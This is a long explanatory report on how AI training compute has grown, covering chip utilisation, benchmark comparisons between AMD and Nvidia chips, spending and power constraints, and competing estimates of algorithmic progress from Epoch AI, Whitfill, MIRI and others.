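In papers, the share of peak speed that a training run achieves is usually called model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. It counts only the operations the model requires, so repeating a calculation to save memory does not raise it. The figures for Beam, *Deep Ignorance* and Llama 3.1 all use dense 16-bit peak speeds.

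| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, normal running | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |
| Beam, including slow restarts | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 18% |
| GLM-423B-A30B | 2026 | 128 to 12,288 GPUs | 33% (average) |
| *Deep Ignorance* model | 2025 | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 40% |

The GLM figure comes from *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), which describes software for training mixture-of-experts models. The system sustained 2.0 quintillion operations per second on 12,288 GPUs, or 164 trillion per chip.

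Beam's utilisation of 18 per cent does not include the time lost to crashes. Multiplying it by the goodput of 77 per cent gives 14 per cent for the whole 21.9 days. The 6ND rule gives a similar figure. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 13 per cent of the 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP its chips could have done at peak speed in that time.

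During normal running, each of Beam's chips did about 470 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 400 trillion for each H100 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run. The newer chip delivered only 1.2 times as much, although its peak is 2.3 times as high. The chip itself is probably not the main reason for the small gain. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports DeepSeek-V3 benchmarks of 368 trillion operations per second on an H100 and 1,233 trillion on a GB300, more than three times as many. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, whereas Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, so its chips multiply larger matrices and exchange less data. The Megatron benchmarks also spread tokens evenly over the experts, which real training does not guarantee.

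Low utilisation is common even at Nvidia. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, reviewed training on several of the company's large internal clusters and found that utilisation averaged about 20 per cent over two weeks, below the 35 to 50 per cent they describe as healthy. Reported figures can also be badly wrong. The training software for one job on 288 GPUs miscounted the model's operations and reported 54 per cent utilisation, while counters on the chips measured only 26 per cent.

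The formula can also understate how much useful work the chips do. When Beam was trained to handle longer texts after its main run, utilisation fell to 14 per cent with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 8 per cent with texts of up to 512,000. These figures are too low because Reflection's count, like the 6ND rule, leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which were only about 2 per cent of the total in the main run but grow quickly as texts get longer.

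No run could reach 100 per cent of the advertised peak anyway. *Deep Ignorance* cites 794.5 trillion operations per second, about 80 per cent of that peak, as the most an H100 achieves on matrix multiplication alone. Nvidia calculates the peak at the chip's highest clock speed, but Pedersen and colleagues explain that the chip keeps adjusting its clock to limit power and heat. The chip also processes matrices in fixed-size blocks and fills any incomplete block with zeros. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, this adds only 2 to 3 per cent to the work on average, but for small ones it can add more than 50 per cent.

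### Two chips on the same test

These losses differ from chip to chip, so the chip with the higher peak speed is not always faster in practice. AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200 are an example. AMD (2026) gives the MI355X a peak of up to 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Doubling Epoch AI's 16-bit figure for the B200 twice gives 8,800 trillion, so the MI355X's peak is about 14 per cent higher.

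In the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training, the B200 was faster. The table gives the times in minutes for systems with eight chips each, as listed by Mujtaba:

| Task | AMD MI355X | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting Llama 2 70B to a new task | 8.27 | 7.86 |
| Training Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8 | 82.2 |

AMD's chip took 5 to 6 per cent longer than Nvidia's, and AMD reports the same gaps. This reversal of their order by peak speed is small and depends on which peak is used for the B200. Dally's figure, without sparsity, is 10,000 trillion operations per second, which would make the two chips equal on paper. Mujtaba's chart labels the Nvidia system GB200, while AMD calls it B200.

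The chip's peak speed was not available for the whole test. Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technical Dive into AMD’s MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* that Llama 2 70B did not reach the required quality with 4-bit arithmetic alone, so AMD's engineers switched to 8 bits partway through the run. The switch halves the chip's peak speed.

Companies perform the same task in MLPerf but can use different numbers of chips. Mujtaba also reports that Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 8B in 4.46 minutes while the "nearest alternative" took 58.63, a 13-fold difference. Nvidia's system had 1,024 GPUs and AMD's had 16. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes the same problem in the companion benchmark for inference, where chipmakers chose different systems, models and scenarios to show their products at their best.

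### Faster software on the same chip

A chip often gets faster after people have bought it, because programmers learn to use it better. According to AMD, the MI355X's MLPerf times improved by 19 per cent on Llama 2 70B and 13 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B in about seven months. Arunachalam and colleagues attribute the gains to improved kernels and a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit training. The chip always had 4-bit circuits, but AMD's earlier entry had not used them.

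Some gains come from software alone. When AMD's engineers rewrote the normalisation routine for the image generator FLUX.1, training became 28 per cent faster. Recording the sequence of kernels and replaying it, as Chen did, added another 5 per cent.

The largest difference in Chen's study came from the choice of software for 4-bit weights. On an L4, generating a token took 62 milliseconds with 16-bit weights. Using 4-bit weights, which are a quarter the size, should have cut this to about 16 milliseconds. One common software package cut it only to 45, while another, with kernels tuned for that generation of chip, reached 17. The second package was therefore 2.6 times as fast as the first on the same hardware, a bigger gain than many new chips bring.

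Gains from better kernels make it harder to separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms. They raise utilisation, so the same chips do more operations in the same time. This counts as more training compute in the four-factor identity, so someone who tracks only compute would attribute the gain to hardware, even though the chips had not changed.

Changes to the model's design are harder still to classify. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts designs in real training runs on a budget of 64 GPUs. One design suited the hardware better than another and did about 1.2 times as much model computation in the same GPU time. Which design is better also depends on how much each operation lowers the loss, which utilisation does not measure.

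## Faster chips and more chips

"Hardware growth" can mean better chips, which come from chip designers, or more chips, which developers get by spending money. *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, was an early attempt to measure both together. It found that training compute for well-known AI systems rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI attributed part of the rise to faster chips, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

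Between 2012 and 2014, most of the systems in the analysis trained on one to eight GPUs, each with a peak of 1 to 2 trillion operations per second. Over the next two years, the largest used 10 to 100 GPUs, each with a peak of 5 to 10 trillion. Developers gained little from using more chips than that, because dividing the training data among them brought diminishing returns. New methods then made it useful to train on more chips, for instance by processing much larger batches of data at each step.

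OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, and often calculated them in two ways. For example, AlexNet's two GPUs, running for five and a half days at an assumed 33 per cent utilisation, would have done 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, while counting the operations in the network itself gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

The tenfold rate did not last. Epoch AI's 2022 study of compute trends notes that OpenAI's trend rested on only 15 systems, and that the researcher Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled soon after. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas tenfold yearly growth would have meant several hundred times as much. But AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time, and growth was still rapid over longer periods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) cites estimates of 4.1-fold growth a year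 since 2010 and 4.2-fold between 2018 and 2024. Over a decade, tenfold yearly growth would multiply compute by 10 billion, and fourfold growth by about a million.

### Dividing up the growth

Google's TPUs make a convenient comparison because Google designs both the chips and the pods, the groups of chips it connects into one supercomputer. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that peak speed per chip rose 100-fold between 2017 and 2025, while the number of chips in a pod rose 36-fold, from 256 to 9,216. The peak speed of a pod therefore rose 3,600-fold. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers accounts for a factor of two, so the increase at 16 bits was 1,800-fold.

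The paper describes the 3,600-fold rise as annual growth of nearly 100 per cent, but that rate would give only a 256-fold rise in eight years. The actual rate is about 180 per cent a year.

Connecting more chips is also an engineering problem. Every four TPUs depend on one ordinary computer, so a job on 2,048 chips needs 512 computers. If each computer works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all 512 work at once only 60 per cent of the time. Since the TPU v4, Google has used optical switches, which redirect light between fibres with tiny mirrors, to connect any working blocks of 64 chips for a job. An Ironwood pod can run four 2,048-chip jobs and still have 16 spare blocks. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several 8,960-chip pods in more than one data centre, so a training run can use more chips than one pod contains.

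Dally made a similar division for Nvidia in his Singapore lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. He said the compute needed to train a leading model rose 10-million-fold between 2012 and about 2024, while a single GPU became 5,000 times as fast. He attributed the remaining factor of 2,000 to running many GPUs in parallel.

His 5,000 is generous to the chips. It counts 4-bit numbers and skipped multiplications, which developers were not using to train large models in 2024. His remainder also has to include longer training runs. Two well-documented runs from either end of the period give a more realistic split:

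| | AlexNet (2012) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak per chip, trillions/s | 1.58 | 989 | 626 | 9.3 |
| Number of chips | 2 | 16,384 | 8,192 | 13.0 |
| Time | 5.5 days | 67 days (calculated) | 12 | 3.6 |
| Utilisation | 33% (assumed) | 40% | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Training compute, FLOP | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 76 million | 26.2 |

Half of the doublings came from using more chips and about a third from faster ones. That third includes the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

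Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started. Peak 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year, which they split into a 1.6-fold rise in the number of chips and a 1.6-fold rise in speed per chip. Machines from the two ends of the period fit this even split. Summit, the leading machine in 2019, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis had 200,000 newer Nvidia chips. That was about seven times as many chips as Summit had, and each was about eight times as fast.

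The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the trends could change if secretive companies disclosed more. Speed per chip grew faster in the dataset than in Epoch AI's trend for AI chips in general, probably because the leading machines use the best chips.

Training compute grew faster than the supercomputers did, partly because developers ran them for longer. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute into three factors by fitting separate trends to the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run for leading models released after 2018. It attributes about 40 per cent of the growth to more chips when the sample is the ten largest models at any time, and 48 per cent when it is the five largest. Longer runs account for about a third, which leaves roughly a quarter or less for faster chips. Epoch AI left out utilisation because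 only 22 models had usable figures and the trend among them was small.

### The latest growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent confidence interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate is based on the five largest models at any time. The largest known training run in the report is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1,600 times the compute used for GPT-3 about five years earlier, or growth of a little over fourfold a year. The most recent part of the trend is the least certain, because data on closed models are sparse after early 2025.

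Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the world's total computing power for AI from chip sales. It estimates those sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, then converts them to "H100-equivalents" by comparing each chip's peak dense 8-bit performance with that of an H100. For example, a million Ironwood chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Most of the confidence intervals span about a factor of two. The total includes chips that owners have retired or not yet switched on.

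By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled during the year. If installation takes three to six months, perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation.

Growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT, to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, while capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, grew an estimated 4.6-fold. The second measure also accounts for memory and communication between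 chips, so peak speed alone understates what the newer chips added for this kind of work.

Training compute for the largest models has therefore grown about twice as fast each year as the supply of new computing power. This was possible because the largest runs initially used only a small part of the available hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that the biggest company-owned supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

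### Spending, electricity and longer runs

Counting chips understates how much of the growth came from developers spending more, because each chip also became more expensive and used more power. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the hardware cost of the leading supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year after inflation. This was faster than the number of chips grew, so each chip, with its share of the networking and other equipment, cost about a fifth more every year. Power use doubled each year, rising about 25 per cent per chip. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and needed 13 megawatts, while Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts.

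The table separates growth from spending more money or using more electricity from growth due to getting more computation per dollar or watt. The last two columns are calculated from the published growth rates.

| What grew | Growth | Growth in money or power | Remaining factor | Share of growth from more money or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading supercomputers, per year | 2.5× | 1.9× (hardware cost) | 1.3× | 70% |
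| Largest training runs, per year | 5× | 3.5× (training cost) | 1.4× | 78% |
| Chips sold worldwide, per year | 2.5× | 1.7× (capital spending) | 1.5× | 58% |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | 17× | 9.5× (electrical power) | 1.8× | 79% |

The third row uses the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, which Epoch AI says has been growing by about 70 per cent a year. The remaining factor of 1.5 closely matches the 49 per cent yearly gain in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured separately. This agreement is reassuring, although capital spending also pays for buildings and other equipment.

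The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that its data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to H100-equivalents by estimating which chips OpenAI used, so the 1.8-fold gain per watt is partly an assumption. OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 capacity for research and training, and used the rest to answer users' requests.

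Developers can also get more computation from the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, but it expects them not to grow beyond about nine months. A developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so a shorter run that begins later may produce a better model by the same date.

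A simple version of this argument reproduces Epoch AI's figure. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and last T years, and that the combined value of chips and algorithms grows at a continuous rate g. The result is then proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so T ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

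On current trends, the longest training runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

### How bought growth can stop

Gains in chip speed last, but doubling the number of chips every year requires a larger purchase every year. If spending on chips stopped growing, better price-performance would still increase the computing power developers bought, but only by about 49 per cent a year instead of 2.5-fold. The compute used for the largest training run now grows tenfold in about 17 months. With constant budgets and runs of constant length, that would take nearly six years.

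Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or spend savings to keep expanding this fast.

A shortage of electricity could stop the growth even if money were available. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the supercomputer trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They think developers could probably obtain the chips and the money, but expect power to be the main constraint. With a fixed power supply, the leading machines would improve only as fast as their energy efficiency, which has risen 34 per cent a year. Developers could partly avoid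 the problem by spreading a training run across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5.

Published construction plans also suggest that growth in computing power at single sites may slow. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, the record would pass 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but the largest site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. Companies may still announce other sites, although a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

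Memory is a third constraint. Every accelerator needs it, so if memory makers cannot expand production fast enough, chip designers cannot ship many more chips, even if they improve the arithmetic circuits. Memory has grown to nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so rising memory prices can also cancel part of the gain in performance per dollar. Epoch AI already saw signs of tight supply in May 2026, when the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent during the year.

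### Suleyman's case for continued growth

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's AI division, expects none of these limits to stop the trend soon. He argues in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026) that faster chips, faster memory, larger networks, better algorithms and investment reinforce one another, so a slowdown in one does not end overall growth. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the forecast because it designs AI chips and sells computing power.

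One of his examples separates the effects of faster chips and more chips unusually well. In 2020, eight V100s took 167 minutes to train the language model BERT in a benchmark. In 2023, eight H100s took 5.5 minutes, a 30-fold gain. Each chip's peak 16-bit speed had risen only eightfold, so better software and numbers stored in fewer bits probably supplied much of the rest. Using 256 H100s, 32 times as many, cut the time to under 20 seconds, about another 16.5-fold gain.

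Suleyman also writes that training compute has grown a trillionfold since 2010, from 10¹⁴ FLOP to over 10²⁶. The trillionfold figure depends on a very small starting point. AlexNet used 5,000 times as much compute as that in 2012, and the rise from AlexNet to 10²⁶ is 200-million-fold. The estimate of 4.1-fold yearly growth since 2010 would give a rise of about 1.6-billion-fold in 15 years.

Suleyman's main forecast is another 1,000-fold increase in "effective compute", which counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, by the end of 2028. Extending current trends gives roughly this result. From April 2026 to the end of 2028, fivefold yearly growth would multiply training compute by about 80. He cites research suggesting that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which would add a factor of about 17, for a combined increase of nearly 1,400-fold.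 But if the largest runs grew only as fast as worldwide chip sales have, at 2.5-fold a year, the combined increase would be about 200-fold.

He names energy as the constraint, but notes that solar power has become nearly 100 times cheaper in 50 years and batteries 97 per cent cheaper in 30. He thinks the industry could plausibly be adding 200 gigawatts of computing capacity every year by 2030. According to Epoch AI, all AI computing drew only tens of gigawatts in 2026. Cheaper panels and batteries make such an expansion more affordable, but companies might still be unable to build and connect the new capacity in time.

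Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. They can therefore grow faster than the world's total for a few years by taking a larger share of it. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing power each year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total.

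If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, as it has recently, capital spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to keep total compute growing fourfold. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI considers possible for 2027, annual spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of the world's current output. Epoch AI concludes that the growth in compute is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", by which it means unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

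OpenAI anticipated this limit in 2018, when it wrote that cost would eventually restrict the number of chips and physics would restrict their efficiency. It thought absolute limits were still far away, because it believed that the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. In 2026, spending on AI chips and data centres alone was approaching $1 trillion a year.

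Suleyman's forecast for 2028 and Epoch AI's warning could both be right, because the leading developers may not run out of room to grow until near the end of the decade. Epoch AI does not predict a sudden halt. Even with constant spending, companies would keep adding new chips to their old ones for years, and each new generation would do more for the same money. Suleyman's forecast for 2030 is harder to defend because the essay does not estimate the total cost of adding 200 gigawatts a year or explain who would pay for it.

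## How algorithmic progress is measured

Suleyman's forecast relies partly on better algorithms halving, every eight months, the compute needed for a given performance. Researchers can't look up this rate on a datasheet, as they can a chip's speed, so they infer it from what models achieved and how much compute their developers used. Their central estimates of the efficiency gain range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year.

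Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most estimates also include gains from better training data, because researchers can rarely separate these from algorithmic gains using the available figures. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which training compute would have to grow for the old method to perform as well.

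Suppose the old method scores 50 on some test with 10²² FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A new method reaches 50 with only 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter as much. If it also gains 10 points per tenfold increase, it scores 56 with 10²² FLOP, and the old method would need 4 × 10²² FLOP to match that. The gain is fourfold at both scores.

Suppose instead that the new method gains 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. It still reaches 50 with a quarter of the compute, but with 10²² FLOP it scores 59, and the old method would need 8 × 10²² FLOP to match that. The gain is fourfold at the old level of performance and eightfold at the new one. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out this ambiguity. Most estimates avoid it by assuming the gain is the same at every scale, an assumption that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025)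 disputes.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

The most direct method is to pick an old result and count the operations that newer methods need to reproduce it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, which had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of test images. They trained later image classifiers, mostly from public code, until each one matched that accuracy. The compute for each classifier is the number of operations per image, multiplied by the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the training set) and the number of epochs.

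| Classifier | Saving in epochs | Saving in operations per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed more operations per epoch than AlexNet but far fewer epochs. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could match AlexNet with a 44th of the compute, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law at its original pace would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

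The result depends on details that have little to do with algorithms. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs but reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how far each training step moves the weights. This barely changed the newer models' final accuracy, but it often made them two to four times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's level.

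This method also can't measure progress on anything that no earlier system could do. AlexNet was a large advance, but the 44-fold saving doesn't include it because the measurement starts from AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown think new capabilities probably account for more progress than the savings they could observe. They suggest that simply scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, until it matched the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

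Other tasks gave different rates. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. These figures exclude gains from lower-precision numbers and better GPU software, so they don't overlap with the hardware gains in earlier sections.

Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in training compute that OpenAI had found by the 25-fold saving up to 2018, and concluded that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold. They called this more speculative than the rest of their paper because it applies the rate from one image task to the largest AI systems of every kind.

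### Fitting a scaling law to past models

Retraining hundreds of language models would cost too much, so later researchers used statistics to estimate how much of the improvement in models came from more compute, and attributed the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the economic growth not explained by capital and labour. A residual also includes the effects of anything the researcher left out or measured badly.

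*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied this approach to image classifiers and found that better algorithms had contributed roughly as much as greater compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, based on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, two standard test collections.

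Their starting point is a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor on the loss, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to data. To add algorithmic progress, the paper replaces N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication, even if the real ones stay the same. A 2023 model therefore counts as larger than a 2018 model of the same size. The paper then estimates the growth rates that best explain the recorded losses.

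Training compute is about 6ND, so the two growth rates add. If effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means the compute needed to reach a fixed loss fell 2.7-fold a year. In the version they published at the NeurIPS conference, their preferred formula gives a doubling time of 6.1 months, or 3.9-fold a year, and the median across all the formulas they tried is 7.5 months. The headline figure is still about eight months, but its 90 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 22 months.

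The same study extrapolates that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth 22,000 times as much compute, though Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. A halving time of 7.5 months gives a factor of about 22,000 over nine years, while 8.4 months gives only about 7,400. They did not observe even a 10,000-fold saving anywhere in their data. They also warn that some methods help only large models, so the total doesn't mean that a tiny model with modern methods could match a huge one.

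"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" separately estimates the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 46, equal to nearly two years of average algorithmic progress. Overall, the paper attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms.

### Whitfill's objection

Compute and algorithms improved over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Few developers have trained an old design with enormous compute or a new one with very little. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude from their data.

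In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) raised a more serious problem. In the fitted formula, all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. In reality, some have better algorithms than others, and they know this when they decide how much compute and data to use. This can bias the estimate even if the researcher has data on an unlimited number of models.

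Suppose two companies release equally good models in the same year. One has better algorithms and uses little data, while the other makes up for worse algorithms with far more data. A researcher who can't see the difference in algorithms would conclude that extra data hardly helps. When later models improve, the researcher would give algorithms too much credit.

The estimate of algorithmic progress can also come out too low. This happens when the companies with the best algorithms also have the most data, which makes data look more useful than it is. In a simulation with a true rate of 45 per cent a year, Whitfill got 93 per cent when better algorithms tended to go with less data, and 16.5 per cent when they tended to go with more. He warns against taking the exact size of these errors seriously, since it depends on his assumption about how much developers differ.

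Later evidence suggests that developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute developers need for the same capability varies by up to 61-fold, while improvements they all share have produced only a 7.5-fold gain over time.

Whitfill judged the direction and size of the bias by comparing two values of β, the exponent for data in the scaling law. Experiments that hold the algorithm constant give about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is the yearly improvement at constant data divided by β, so an exponent nine times too small makes that rate too high by the same factor.

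If the correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed would take more than six years to halve, instead of 8.4 months. A halving time of 8.4 months corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 0.99 a year. A ninth of that is 0.11, so the compute needed would fall by about a tenth each year.

Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass. A simpler explanation for part of the gap between the exponents may be that the experimental value comes from a formula with a floor on loss, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues generally left the floor out. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.0. With an exponent of 0.37, ten times as much data cuts the 0.3 above the floor to 0.13, for a total of 1.83. A formula without a floor needs an exponent of only 0.04 to produce the same fall. However, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that including a floor does not change their halving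 times in practice.

The ninefold correction is therefore probably too large, but the objection is still valid. Anson Ho, the lead author of the criticised study, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using data in which something unrelated to algorithm quality changed how much compute developers used.

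### The Rosetta Stone estimate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided part of the problem by first measuring the effect of compute among models with the same algorithms and data. They also replaced text prediction with a broader measure of capability. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before leading models score close to the maximum, so the researchers combined 38 of them into one scale. For each of 179 models, they estimated a capability C, and for each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, such that

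score = σ(a × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Suppose an old and a new model have the same capability. Then

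k × ln F_old + b_old = k × ln F_new + b_new

F_old ÷ F_new = e^((b_new − b_old)/k)

The saving in compute therefore depends on how much b has risen and on k. To find k, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared small and large models within each of three families from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to capability. With that k, b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the yearly gain is

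e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 6

The three families give quite different values of k, though. The table's third column changes only k and leaves the rise in b at 0.297. The last two columns give the published results, which also use a recalculated b.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain if b rises by 0.297 | Recalculated rise in b | Published yearly gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
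| All models together | 0.22 | 3.9× | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4.4× | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5.2× | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 5.9× | 0.297 | 6× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 12× | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) |

A lower k raises the estimate twice. It makes each unit of b worth more compute, and it also leaves more of the observed improvement for b to explain. If capability rises by 0.55 a year while compute grows by a factor G, then b rises by 0.55 − k × ln G, and the yearly gain becomes

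e^(0.55/k) ÷ G

The central estimate implies a G of about 4.5, close to the growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured. With that value, the formula gives 2.7, 3.5, 4.7, 5.9 and 22 for the five rows, almost the same as the published results. Nearly all the disagreement in the table therefore comes from k.

Each family has only four models, so the average k depends on just twelve. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a low value. They trust that value less but had no strong reason to exclude it. Using all models together gives more data but brings back the problem that later models had both more compute and better algorithms. This makes compute look more useful than it is and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. The data do not narrow the range further than 1 to 50.

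### Catching up with an old capability

The highest of these estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and their scores on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, the paper identifies the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell.

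On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, gives about 60-fold, or a halving every two months. After also considering other studies, MIRI expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

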